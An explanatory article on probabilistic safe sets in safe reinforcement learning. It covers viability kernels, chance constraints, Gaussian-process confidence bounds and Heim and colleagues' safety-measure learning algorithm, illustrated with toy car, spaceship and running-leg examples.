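# Probabilistic safe sets and chance-constrained regions in safe reinforcement learning

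## What counts as safe, and what the probability is about

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent reads the state of a system (for a car, its position and speed) and picks an action, such as how hard to brake. The system then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state, and the agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward over time. Finding it requires exploration, which means trying actions whose outcomes are not yet known. A bad guess in a computer game only forces a restart, but on a physical machine it can crash a drone or knock over a robot. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Learnable Safety Measure* that such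 failures take up time, require repairs, and often teach the agent little.

Safe reinforcement learning studies how to make failures rare or rule them out. One approach confines the agent to a region of states and actions believed to avoid failure. Designers seldom know the exact region, so they include each state or action whose probability of being safe exceeds a chosen confidence level. A high level gives a small cautious set, in which the agent may act, while a lower level gives a larger optimistic set. The agent still has to learn about the points that are in the optimistic set but not the cautious one. Both sets estimate the region from which failure is actually avoidable, which does not depend on what anyone knows.

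### Failed, unviable and viable states

Suppose a car that can brake but not steer is driving at 20 metres per second towards a wall. At full braking it slows by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. It can still stop in time from 30 metres away, but at 15 metres a crash is unavoidable, even though the car is still undamaged. Whether the car can stop in time depends on its speed as well as its position. At 10 metres per second it needs only about 6 metres, so it could stop from 15 metres away.

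The *failure set* contains the states the system must never enter, here those in which the car touches the wall. An *unviable* state has not failed, but no choice of actions from it avoids failure, as with the fast car at 15 metres. The *viability kernel* is the largest set of states from which some choice of actions avoids failure for all time. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) explains why a controller needs to know more than the failure set. At 15 metres, the car can still obey a rule that only forbids entering the failure set on the next step, but it soon reaches a state where every action breaks that rule. Any trajectory that leaves the kernel fails within finite time, so no larger set would be safe.

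A state is in the viability kernel if some choice of actions from it can avoid failure, but other choices may still lead to failure. A driver 30 metres from the wall who never brakes will crash. Safety therefore also depends on the action, and the *viable set* contains the state-action pairs whose next state lies in the viability kernel. Suppose the driver decides every half second. Full braking at 30 metres brings the car to 21 metres and 16 metres per second, from where it needs 16 metres to stop, so this pair is viable. Holding the speed brings the car to 20 metres, where it needs 25 metres to stop, so this pair is not viable. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) states that a policy must choose only from the viable set if it is to avoid failure from every viable state for all time. The number of viable actions available in a state is its safety measure, which refines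 the yes-or-no classification used here.

### Computing the kernel, and why grids run out

These concepts come from viability theory, the mathematics of systems that evolve under constraints on their state. The theory dates from 1976, and the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin set it out in the 1991 book *Viability Theory*. Its basic algorithm works by deletion. Start with all states that have not failed. Delete every state that has no action leading to a state still in the set. Repeat until a round deletes nothing. In the notation of Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, with K₀ as the set of allowed states and F(x) as the set of states reachable from x in one step,

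Kₙ₊₁ = { x in Kₙ : F(x) and Kₙ have at least one state in common },

and under mild technical conditions the states that survive every round are exactly the viability kernel.

A small example shows how the deletions spread backwards from failure. A cart stands on a slope that steepens towards a cliff. It has five possible positions, with position 5 at the foot of the cliff. The agent can push the cart uphill or let it coast.

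| Position | Pushing leads to | Coasting leads to | Fate in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | stays |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | stays |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | deleted in round two |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | deleted in round one |
| 5 | none (failed) | none (failed) | excluded at the start |

The algorithm starts with positions 1 to 4. In round one it deletes position 4, where both actions end at the foot of the cliff. Position 3 survives this round because pushing there leads to position 4, which was in the set when the round began. Round two deletes position 3, because position 4 is no longer in the set. Round three deletes nothing, because pushing from position 1 or 2 leads to position 1, so the kernel is {1, 2}. In general, the states left after n rounds are those from which the system can avoid failure for at least n steps. The viable set contains both actions at position 1 and pushing at position 2. Coasting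 at position 2 is the only action that leads out of the kernel. If the agent pushes from then on, it crashes two steps later, so an agent that learns only from crashes will at first blame a later action instead of the coasting.

The kernel excludes far more states in some systems than in others. Heim and Spröwitz ran the deletion on state-action pairs for two simple models of a running leg, using an 800 by 800 grid of hopping heights and landing angles. They found that nearly every step that did not end in a fall led to a viable state. Liniger and Lygeros computed the kernel for a miniature race car, and only about 35 percent of the grid points on the track belonged to it. At the rest, the car was still on the track but, according to their model, bound to leave it.

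The difficulty is the size of the grid. A computer cannot store a continuum of states, so the programmer divides each state variable into, say, 100 values. Two variables then give 10,000 grid points, four give 100 million, and six give a trillion. Storing one byte for each of those trillion points would take a terabyte. Liniger and Lygeros had already simplified their car from six state variables to four, but their two grids still had about 66 million and 157 million points, and the kernels took roughly 5 and 12 hours to compute. With a stored kernel, the planner's median computing time fell from 44 milliseconds to about one, and lap times improved. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a closely related grid method, at five or six state variables. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi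 Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) treats the exact grid solution as infeasible for a quadrotor with ten. Special classes of system allow up to about ten variables, according to Heim and Spröwitz, and neural networks can approximate the answer in higher dimensions, though with some error.

Computing the kernel on a grid also introduces rounding error. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that a kernel computed at finite resolution may count unsafe states as safe. Liniger and Lygeros guard against this by treating the rounding error as an opponent that pushes the car in the worst direction, and keeping only the states that remain safe. This extends the guarantee from each grid point to the whole cell around it, but raises the computing time to about 44 hours on the coarse grid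 and four and a half days on the fine one. The guarantee still covers only the simplified model of the car. When they simulated the fuller model, the four controllers that used a kernel broke the track limits in zero to six of 10,000 time steps, and the versions that accounted for rounding error did no better than the others. The guarantee's dependence on the model's accuracy is one reason to use probabilities.

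### Ignorance and noise

A *chance constraint* requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability, for example that a car stay on the track with probability at least 0.95. The chance can come from two quite different sources, and the number means little until we know where it comes from.

*Model uncertainty* is incomplete knowledge of the system. For example, a delivery robot may reach a ramp without data on how slippery it is. The ramp's friction is fixed, and a short test drive would reveal it. *Process noise* is randomness in the system itself, such as the gusts that hit a drone. More flights let the agent estimate how strong gusts usually are, but not predict the next one. Researchers often call these epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, respectively.

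A 95 percent chance of safety has different consequences depending on whether the uncertainty is about a fixed condition or about what happens on each attempt. Suppose there is a 95 percent probability that the ramp has enough grip, and that grip alone decides the outcome. If the robot drives up 100 times, there is a 95 percent chance that every attempt succeeds. Otherwise the first attempt fails, so a single success shows that the ramp has enough grip. Now suppose the grip is known to be sufficient, but a random disturbance topples the robot on 5 percent of attempts, independently each time. The chance of surviving 100 attempts is then 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 percent, and past successes don't change the chance that the next attempt fails.

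The border between process noise and model uncertainty is partly a modelling choice. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a richer model can turn what a simpler one treats as irreducible noise into structure that data can resolve. In the same wind, for example, a drone with a wind sensor faces less noise than one without. Within a given model, a learner can try to measure the two separately. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026), Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues train several neural networks on the same data, each of which predicts the next state and a variance. They use the predicted variances to estimate process noise, and the disagreement between the networks' mean predictions to estimate model uncertainty. Their safety filter, which replaces a proposed action with a nearby one judged safe, admits only plans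 that stay where noise makes up a large enough share of the total variance. The agent can therefore be allowed into a turbulent but familiar region, but it is kept out of a calm region without data until it has learned more about it.

Noise also affects the definition of the kernel. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) require a policy that avoids failure at all times with probability one, which a single freak gust can make impossible. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only a high probability of avoiding failure over a finite number of steps.

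### One step or the whole trajectory

A chance constraint must also specify the event whose probability it limits. It can apply to each time step separately or to the whole trajectory, which the control literature calls a joint chance constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) writes the joint version as an upper limit on the probability that the agent visits an unsafe state at least once during an episode. This is usually what people mean by "safe with 95 percent probability", and it is much harder to enforce than a per-step constraint. If each step carries an independent 1 percent risk of failure, an agent gets through 100 steps without failure only about 37 percent of the time.

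The usual way to bound the risk of a whole run using the risks of its steps is Boole's inequality, also known as the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Keeping the risk of every step below 0.05 percent therefore keeps the risk of a 100-step run below 5 percent. The limits can differ between steps as long as their sum stays within the limit for the run. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) builds on this freedom, which lets a controller accept more risk where the track is narrow.

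The bound never understates the total risk, but it can overstate it, by an amount that depends on the source of the uncertainty. For independent noise it is nearly exact: a risk of 0.05 percent at each of 100 steps gives a true total of 4.9 percent, and the bound gives 5 percent. If the uncertainty is about a single fixed quantity, such as the friction of the ramp, the steps can all succeed or fail together. The true total may then be as low as 0.05 percent, which makes the constraint up to a hundred times stricter than necessary. The problem grows with the length of the task. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) discusses a bound in which going from one step to the whole trajectory widens the margin around the predicted path by a term that grows slowly with the number of steps.

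The problem of the car at 15 metres also applies to per-step constraints. In position 3 on the slope, pushing is certain to avoid failure on the next step, but the cart will still fail later. A per-step constraint protects the system only if it requires the next state to be viable, and checking this requires knowing the kernel.

The joint version has its own weakness, which is that an agent allowed to fail 5 percent of the time can fail deliberately to reduce its cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-step example with two actions, one that has zero cost and always fails, and another that has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the constraint requires success with probability 0.25, the lowest-cost policy chooses each action half the time. Deliberate failure may be acceptable where a violation is reversible, as when an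 office warms to 26 °C instead of 23 °C. It makes no sense for an airliner, because saving fuel after a crash has no value. The paper proposes minimising cost over safe trajectories only. In the example, the optimal policy then always takes the action that can succeed, which doubles the probability of success to 0.5. In a simulated delivery task that required success with probability 0.6, the standard policy sometimes abandoned the delivery, and the new one lowered the average cost of successful trips from 21.8 to 19.7.

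### Gaussian processes

To apply any of these constraints under model uncertainty, a learner needs a probability for states and actions it has never tried. It often gets this probability from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a mean and a standard deviation at every point.

Suppose a robot has measured the grip of a floor at a few places along a corridor. Countless curves fit these measurements. *An Intuitive Tutorial to Gaussian Process Regression* (2020) describes a Gaussian process as "a probability distribution over possible functions", which each new observation updates. The user first supplies a covariance function, or kernel (unrelated to the viability kernel), which determines how similar the values at two points should be given the distance between them. After the measurements, the plausible values at any one place follow a normal distribution.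 Its mean μ is the best estimate, and its standard deviation σ indicates how far off that estimate may be.

*Learning Structures in Earth Observation Data with Gaussian Processes* (2020) illustrates this with six data points between −2 and +2. The band of two standard deviations around the mean is close to ±0.2 where the points are dense. Below −1.5, where there are no points, the band widens to ±2 and the mean returns to zero, as in the model before any data were added. The variance formula in *Gaussian Processes* (2015) contains the locations of the measurements but not their values. So with the covariance function fixed, σ depends on where the robot has taken measurements, and a surprising measurement has the same effect on σ as an expected one at the same location.

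The probability that the unknown value exceeds a threshold λ is Φ((μ − λ)/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For example, the robot may need a grip above 0.3, and the model's best estimate μ may be 0.5 at three places. At the first, σ is 0.1, so the estimate lies two standard deviations above the threshold and the probability of enough grip is 97.7 percent. At the second, σ is 0.2 and the probability is 84 percent. At the third, far from any measurement, σ is 0.4 and the probability is 69 percent. A confidence level of 95 percent admits only the first place, while a level of 60 percent admits all three. Heim and colleagues apply the same calculation to the safety measure. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses it at each time step to make a batch-process controller cautious while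 data are scarce, but treats some constraints as penalties, which the controller can trade against its other goals.

Such a probability applies to one point at a time. If each of 1,000 points along the corridor has enough grip with probability 0.95, the probability that the whole corridor does can be lower, just as the probability that a whole trajectory is safe can be lower than the probability that each step is. The probability at each point also depends on the covariance function. If that function is chosen for grip that changes gradually, but the floor has an oil patch with a sharp edge, σ will be too small just beyond the edge, and the model will give a high probability of enough grip where the robot slips.

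## A measure of safety: counting the actions that avoid failure

An agent can compare a threshold with a physical quantity, such as grip, or with a non-physical one. Heim and colleagues use the safety measure, which counts the viable actions available in a state, because a viable state may offer many such actions or just one. *Viability in State-Action Space* (Heim, 2019) describes the measure as an indication of how easily a robot can avoid failure.

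### The toy spaceship

Heim and colleagues introduce the measure with a toy model small enough to work out by hand. A spaceship hovers at one of five positions, numbered from the top down, and position 5 is a crash. Gravity is stronger near the ground. At each step the ship can fall freely or fire its thrusters at one of two levels. Positions 1, 2 and 3 form the viability kernel, and position 4 is unviable. At position 3 only one action avoids failure, and the ship can never climb back to position 1 or 2.

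The transitions in the table below are illustrative. They fit these facts but are not copied from the paper's map. Gravity pulls the ship down by one position per step at position 1, by two at position 2, and so on. Weak thrust lifts it by one position and strong thrust by three. The ship cannot rise above position 1 or sink below position 5. Each cell gives the next position, with the measure of that state-action pair in brackets.

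| Position | Fall | Weak thrust | Strong thrust | Safety measure Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (2) | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 3 |
| 2 | 4 (0) | 3 (1) | 1 (3) | 2 |
| 3 | 5 (0) | 5 (0) | 3 (1) | 1 |
| 4 | 5 (0) | 5 (0) | 5 (0) | 0 |
| 5 | none (crashed) | none (crashed) | none (crashed) | 0 |

The safety measure Λ(s) of a state s is the number of viable actions in that state. At position 2, falling leads to the unviable position 4, but both levels of thrust lead to viable positions, so Λ(2) = 2. If the thrust could take any value in a range, the measure would be the total length of the viable part of that range.

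The measure extends to state-action pairs through the state that comes next:

Λ_Q(s, a) = Λ(s′), where s′ is the state that action a leads to from s.

At position 2, weak thrust has a measure of 1 and strong thrust a measure of 3. Both actions are viable, but weak thrust takes the ship to position 3, where it must fire at full strength on every later step to stay in the air. An agent that knows Λ_Q can compare actions without predicting where they lead. It can also recover Λ by counting the actions with a positive value. At position 2 the three values are 0, 1 and 3, so Λ is 2 there. Computing Λ_Q from Λ requires the transition map.

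### Safe level sets

For a threshold λ of zero or more, Heim and colleagues define two safe level sets. The first, S_λ, contains the states with Λ(s) > λ. The second, Q_λ, contains the state-action pairs that lead to a state in S_λ. For the toy they are:

| Threshold λ | States in S_λ | Pairs in Q_λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | any action at 1; weak or strong thrust at 2; strong thrust at 3 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | any action at 1; strong thrust at 2 |
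| 2 | 1 | weak or strong thrust at 1; strong thrust at 2 |

At threshold 2, strong thrust at position 2 belongs to Q_λ even though position 2 is not in S_λ, because membership in Q_λ depends only on the state the action leads to.

At threshold 0, S₀ is the viability kernel and Q₀ is the viable set, because a state has at least one viable action exactly when it lies in the kernel.

This argument needs a small correction when actions are continuous. In one simulation by Heim and colleagues, a spaceship's position s, again measured downwards, changes at the rate 0.1 + tanh(0.75s) − a. The thrust a lies between 0 and 0.5, and the ship crashes when s reaches 2. Once s passes about 0.56, gravity exceeds the maximum thrust and a crash is unavoidable. At exactly that position, full thrust holds the ship in place, and anything less lets it sink. The state is therefore viable, but a single thrust value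 has no length, so Λ is zero and threshold 0 excludes the state.

Here the loss is only the edge of the kernel, but Heim and Spröwitz describe an extreme case in which the viable set is a single line through the state-action space. Every state is then viable, but exactly one deterministic policy avoids failure, and the measure is zero everywhere. A robot with imprecise motors could hardly follow that policy, so the zero measure reflects its chance of avoiding failure better than the term "viable" does.

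### What a graded measure adds

Suppose a fault makes the spaceship take a random one of its three actions on 1 percent of steps. At position 3, two of the three actions crash the ship, so if it hovers there, it has a 49 percent chance of crashing within 100 steps. If it instead hovers at position 1 with weak thrust, and uses strong thrust to return whenever a fault drops it to position 2, the chance is about 0.14 percent. Both positions are in the viability kernel, but the measure is 1 at position 3 and 3 at position 1.

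The measure is not a probability, however. Positions 2 and 3 have different measures, but if the fault always cuts the thrust, they are equally dangerous, because falling is fatal from both. One alternative is the average time until the first failure under a given pattern of disturbances. Heim points out that this average accounts for the probabilities, but engineers must recompute it whenever the disturbances change. The safety measure depends only on the dynamics and the failure set.

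Heim and Spröwitz found a similar difference between their two running-leg models, one with a linear spring and one with a nonlinear spring. The viability kernels were the same, but the viable set of the nonlinear leg was 36 percent larger. They then added a bounded error to the landing angle and checked whether any policy could still avoid failure forever. No policy could do so for the linear leg once the error exceeded 10.75 degrees in either direction, but the nonlinear leg tolerated errors of up to 20 degrees.

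They also tuned the simulated springs of a one-legged robot to make its viable set as large as possible. The set grew from 8 to 23 percent of the normalised state-action space but the kernel barely changed, so a designer looking only at the kernel would have missed both improvements.

A graded measure also warns that the boundary is near, which knowing only that a state is viable does not. Suppose the driver of the car heading towards a wall at 20 metres per second can choose any braking strength from 0 to 8 metres per second squared every half second. At 30 metres from the wall, any braking above 3.8 is viable, so the measure is 4.2. It falls to 2.6 at 28 metres and 0.9 at 26 metres, and reaches zero at 25 metres. A straight line through the values at 30 and 28 metres reaches zero at 24.8 metres, so a driver could use those two values to locate the boundary to within about 20 centimetres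 without approaching it.

The estimate in this example is slightly too generous, which is a reason to keep a margin. The estimate also depends on the measure shrinking gradually. In a simulation of the linear leg, Heim and colleagues let an agent estimate the measure from its own trials, and at most edges of the viable set its estimate approached the true boundary with few or no failures. At one edge the measure drops abruptly, because beyond that edge the foot would have to start below the ground. The agent needed many more failures to find the boundary there.

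### Can an agent hold a safety level?

Heim and colleagues state that an agent choosing from Q_λ can maintain a safety level of λ indefinitely. This is true at threshold 0, because every state in the viability kernel has an action that leads back into it.

At higher thresholds, an action in the safe level set can lead to a state where no action belongs to the set. Consider three states, A, B and C, with three actions each. Every action in C leads to A, and every action in A leads to B. In B, one action leads back to B and the other two cause a failure. All three states are viable, and their measures are Λ(C) = 3, Λ(A) = 3 and Λ(B) = 1. With a threshold of 2, the actions in C belong to the safe level set because they lead to A. No action in A belongs to it, because they all lead to B, where the measure is only 1.

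The statement fails because Λ counts the actions that lead into the viability kernel, and these need not lead into the smaller set S_λ. The problem does not appear in the toy spaceship example because the ship can stay at position 1 and so hold any level up to 2.

Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, call a set of state-action pairs a control constraint if every pair in it leads to a state for which the set contains at least one action. They note that the viable set is the largest control constraint, but that not all of its subsets are control constraints. In the example, Q_λ at threshold 2 consists of the three actions in C. All of them lead to A, for which the set contains no action, so the set is not a control constraint.

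Running the deletion algorithm for the viability kernel on only the states in S_λ fixes this. In the example, the algorithm starts with A and C. It deletes A in the first round, because every action there leads to B, and C in the second, because every action there leads to A. No states remain, so the agent cannot hold level 2 from any state. For the spaceship, the algorithm deletes no states at any threshold below 3. Massiani and colleagues also show that the union of two control constraints is a control constraint. Any level set therefore contains a single largest subset in which the agent can hold the level, though it may be empty.

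Even in the repaired set, an agent may have only one action that keeps it from dropping below the threshold. If a disturbance replaces that action with another viable one, the agent avoids failure but may fall below the threshold. Protecting against a known range of errors requires a stricter rule for deleting state-action pairs, which Heim and Spröwitz used for the two legs. They keep a pair only if every action within the error range around it also stays in the set and leads to a state that still has such an action. This rule accounts for how the viable actions are arranged as well as how many there are. Ten degrees of viable landing angles allow for an error of up to five degrees around the middle only if they form one block rather than ten separate blocks of one degree.

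Both repairs need the transition map, which the agents Heim and colleagues consider do not have. Their learning algorithm does not require the agent to be able to maintain a given level of safety. If no action passes the cautious test, the agent takes the one with the highest estimated probability of passing. A threshold above zero therefore makes the agent prefer states with more room for error, but does not guarantee that it will always have that room.

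### Safety functions chosen by a designer

In most earlier work on safe exploration with Gaussian processes, a designer chose the safety function. Heim and colleagues give the examples of a limit on engine temperature, a minimum performance for a quadrotor's controller, and a limit on the slope of the ground for a rover. They object that these quantities only indicate what might cause a failure, and that designers often set the limits more strictly than necessary.

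In the car example, the designer might use the distance to the wall as the safety function. A limit of 25 metres protects a car travelling at 20 metres per second but is needlessly strict for a slower one. A lower limit would give the slower car more freedom, but it would also allow states from which the faster car cannot stop in time. The safety measure avoids this conflict because it is based on the actions that still prevent a crash, and these depend on speed as well as distance. The designer only has to specify what counts as a failure.

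The measure still depends partly on the designer, because it counts actions as the designer defines them. At position 1, weak and strong thrust both leave the spaceship where it is, but they count as two actions. Adding a third thrust level would change the numbers without making the ship any safer there. A threshold of 2 has no meaning outside its own system, whereas an engineer can often take a temperature limit from a data sheet.

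The greater drawback is that no sensor can read the safety measure. A rover can measure the slope where it stands, and a thermometer can show that an engine is getting hot before anything breaks. But an agent that does not know the transition map knows the safety measure's value for certain only when it fails, and that value is zero. It has to estimate every other value from its estimates for the states that follow. Heim and colleagues therefore do not guarantee safety until the estimates have converged. They recommend the method for systems that are hard to model and on which failures are costly but not critical, such as soft robots and small to mid-sized legged robots.

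## Learning the safe set with a cautious and an optimistic estimate

No sensor can read the safety measure, so an agent has to learn it by trial and error. Heim and colleagues give an algorithm that requires neither the transition map nor the failure set. The agent tries an action, observes the next state, and learns whether it has failed. It keeps two estimates of the viable set, choosing actions from the cautious one and using the optimistic one to estimate how many viable actions the next state offers.

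### An estimate built on other estimates

In the simplest version there are finitely many states and actions, and the agent keeps a table with an estimate of Λ_Q for every pair. After trying action a in state s and arriving in s′, it replaces the entry for (s, a):

new entry = 0 if s′ is a failure, otherwise the estimated Λ(s′).

The estimated Λ(s′) is the number of actions at s′ whose entries are above zero. Basing one estimate on another in this way is called bootstrapping.

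In the toy spaceship example, the agent starts with every entry at 3, as if no action were dangerous. It then tries all twelve pairs at positions 1 to 4 and recounts the positive entries at each position. Repeating these steps brings the entries to their true values.

| Estimated Λ | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After 12 trials | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
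| After 24 trials | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| True measure | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Five of the first twelve trials end in a crash: falling and weak thrust at position 3, and all three actions at position 4. Falling at position 2 leads to position 4, which still has an estimated measure of 3, so the agent records a 3 for a fatal action. In the second round the estimate for position 4 is 0, so the entry for falling at position 2 also drops to 0. The third round corrects the last wrong entry, for falling at position 1, from 3 to 2. By then the ship has crashed 15 times in 36 trials.

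An estimate that is too low may never rise to the correct value. Suppose the agent already knows that falling and weak thrust are fatal at position 3, but its entry for strong thrust there is wrongly 0. The estimated measure of position 3 is then 0. If the agent tries strong thrust, the ship survives and stays at position 3, but the agent records the estimated measure of the state it arrived in, which is 0. Repeating the trial doesn't change the entry. The error also spreads to position 2. Weak thrust there leads to position 3, so the agent records a 0 for that action too and counts one viable action at position 2 instead of two.

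Overestimates do not last, because an agent that keeps trying actions it wrongly considers viable eventually crashes and records their true value of zero. To find the whole viable set, the agent should therefore start with estimates that are too high. But if it also chooses its actions by those estimates, it will crash often. Heim and colleagues therefore use one set to find the viable actions and another to choose which actions to take.

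### What the convergence theorem covers

Heim and colleagues prove that, in the table version, the estimate for every state-action pair outside the viable set converges to 0. They assume a finite number of states and actions, deterministic dynamics, and infinite random sampling over all pairs.

The proof works backwards from failure. No run that starts in an unviable state can visit the same state twice, because the agent could then repeat the loop forever and never fail. If there are n unviable states, every such run therefore fails within n steps. In at least one of these states, every action fails immediately, and once the agent has tried them all, the estimated measure of that state stays at 0. The next to reach 0 are the states from which the agent can survive at most one more step, and so on. Once all unviable states are at 0, any action that leads from a viable state out of the kernel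 gets a 0 the next time the agent tries it. This is the same deletion algorithm as for the viability kernel, except that it uses observed crashes instead of a transition map.

The theorem alone gives only an upper bound. Once all unviable pairs are at 0, the agent can no longer count too many viable actions, but it can still count too few, as at position 3. An optimistic start prevents this. A viable action leads to a state with at least one viable action, and if the entry for that next action is still above 0, the agent records a positive number for the first. No viable action can therefore be the first to drop to 0, so the estimates converge to the true measure.

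Determinism matters because it lets a single crash prove that an action is not viable. If a gust could cause a crash after an otherwise viable action, one unlucky trial would set that action's entry to 0, and the agent might never raise it again. The sampling condition is also demanding, because it requires the agent to try the fatal actions too. Heim and colleagues call the two conditions typical of learning without a model, but impractical. Massiani and colleagues, who later reused the algorithm, add that learning the entire viable set takes a great many samples and is often unnecessary.

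### Two confidence levels

For continuous states and actions, a Gaussian process replaces the table. It is fitted to the pairs the agent has tried and the value recorded for each, and it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for Λ_Q(q) at any pair q. The designer can put prior knowledge into the mean, for example by setting it high around a known safe way of operating. Heim and colleagues use a covariance function with a length scale for each variable, which describes how quickly the measure changes with that variable.

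The probability that the measure exceeds a threshold λ is Φ((μ − λ)/σ), as in the example of the floor's grip. The two sets are:

optimistic set = all pairs q for which P(Λ_Q(q) > 0) > γ_opt

cautious set = all pairs q for which P(Λ_Q(q) > λ_caut) > γ_caut

Here γ_opt and γ_caut are the confidence levels, and λ_caut is an extra safety margin. The optimistic set contains the pairs that are likely enough to be viable. The cautious set contains the pairs that lead, with higher confidence, to a state with more than a minimum amount of viable actions.

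Take γ_opt = 0.6, γ_caut = 0.9 and λ_caut = 0.1, with actions that range from 0 to 1, so that the margin is a tenth of the full range. Three pairs then come out as follows:

| Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | P(Λ_Q > 0) | P(Λ_Q > 0.1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.996 | 0.99 | in both sets |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.79 | optimistic set only |
| −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.25 | in neither set |

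The pair in the middle row is in the uncertain region because its standard deviation is too large, even though its mean is well above the margin. If further trials nearby left the mean at 0.5 and reduced the standard deviation below 0.31, the pair would enter the cautious set.

At these levels, a pair enters the optimistic set if μ is above 0.25σ, and the cautious set if μ is above 0.1 + 1.28σ. The uncertain region lies between these limits. It shrinks as the agent learns but does not vanish, because pairs with a measure between 0 and 0.1 remain in it even when σ is close to 0. The estimate then shows that these pairs are viable, and only the margin of 0.1 keeps them out of the cautious set.

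The cautious set lies inside the optimistic one whenever γ_caut is at least as high as γ_opt and λ_caut is at least 0. A measure above λ_caut is then also above 0, so any pair that passes the strict test also passes the lenient one. Without this condition, the agent could choose actions that it excludes when counting viable ones. If the two confidence levels in the example were swapped, the pair in the middle row would be in the cautious set, because 0.79 is above 0.6, but not in the optimistic set, because 0.84 is below 0.9.

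Although the cautious set lies inside the optimistic set, it may still contain pairs that are not viable, and the optimistic set may omit pairs that are. For example, a viable pair with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1 has a probability of only 0.58 of exceeding 0, so it fails the lenient test at 0.6. The agent then leaves the pair out of the count and records too low a value for every action that leads to that state. This is the same kind of error as the false zero at position 3. Because of such errors, the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to converge to the true measure when it uses confidence bounds. Heim and colleagues accept this because in their simulations the estimates still settled on conservative subsets of the viable set, with far fewer failures than an optimistic agent would risk.

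### One step of the algorithm

At each step, the agent computes both sets from the Gaussian process. From the actions in its current state that belong to the cautious set, it takes the one with the highest variance, because its outcome will be the most informative about the measure. For example, if one qualifying action has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and another has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.45, their probabilities of exceeding the margin are 99 and 91 percent, and the agent takes the second. The agent therefore tends to choose actions that barely qualify for the cautious set, and its risk is higher than the average over that set.

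The cautious set can grow even though the agent does not deliberately enter the uncertain region while a cautious action is available. Each trial also reduces the standard deviation at neighbouring pairs. The pairs with the highest variance usually lie near the edge of the set, far from earlier trials, and if the agent records high values there, pairs just beyond the edge begin to pass the strict test.

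If no action in the current state qualifies, the agent takes the one most likely to exceed the margin, whatever its variance. For example, it prefers an action with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2 to one with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, because the first has an 84 percent chance of exceeding the margin and the second has 79 percent. This fallback is useful in a viable state that the agent knows little about, but in an unviable state it can only delay the failure.

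If the agent survives the step, it measures how much of the action range in the new state belongs to the optimistic set and stores the result as the value of the state-action pair it just tried. For example, if a spaceship's thrust can range from 0 to 0.5 and every thrust from 0.2 up belongs to the optimistic set in the new state, the agent stores 0.3. It then updates the Gaussian process and continues from there.

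If the step ends in a failure, the agent stores a 0 and restarts in a random state from the cautious set. That is easy in a simulation, but on hardware someone has to pick up the robot and put it in the required state. Restarting only in states that seem safe is also not always best for learning. In a separate study of learning from rewards, Heim found that occasionally starting a robot in a state from which it is bound to fail can be more reliable. The robot can still gather useful information before it fails, as long as the failure is not too abrupt and the robot survives it.

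The algorithm uses no reward. The agent explores only to learn the measure, and Heim and colleagues leave open how to balance this exploration against performing a task well.

### A spaceship and a running leg

Heim and colleagues tested the algorithm in two simulations, each with one state variable and one action variable. In both, they raised the thresholds linearly with every sample, a schedule they describe as a heuristic. Low values early on let the agent explore quickly, and higher values later reduced failures and sped up convergence.

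The first simulation used the continuous spaceship, which could change its thrust only once per second. Heim and colleagues chose these dynamics to make unviable states a prominent problem. Position 0.7, for example, is already unviable, but full thrust from there delays the crash by almost five seconds. The agent makes five decisions in that time, and only the last receives a true zero. The earlier four receive the agent's current estimates for the states that follow.

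They also gave the Gaussian process a deliberately poor prior, so that most of the initial optimistic set and a substantial region of the initial cautious set lay outside the true viable set. After 250 samples, the optimistic set and the measure were close to the truth, and 8 percent of the samples, about 20, had ended in a crash. This figure excludes the unviable actions before each crash, so the agent left the viable set more often, or stayed outside it longer, than the crashes alone indicate.

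The second simulation modelled a runner as an 80-kilogram point mass on a springy leg one metre long, with a spring stiffness similar to the human average. The agent chooses the angle at which the leg will land once per stride, at the highest point of the flight phase. The state is the share of the runner's energy at that moment that is in its height rather than its forward speed. Falling and reversing direction both count as failures.

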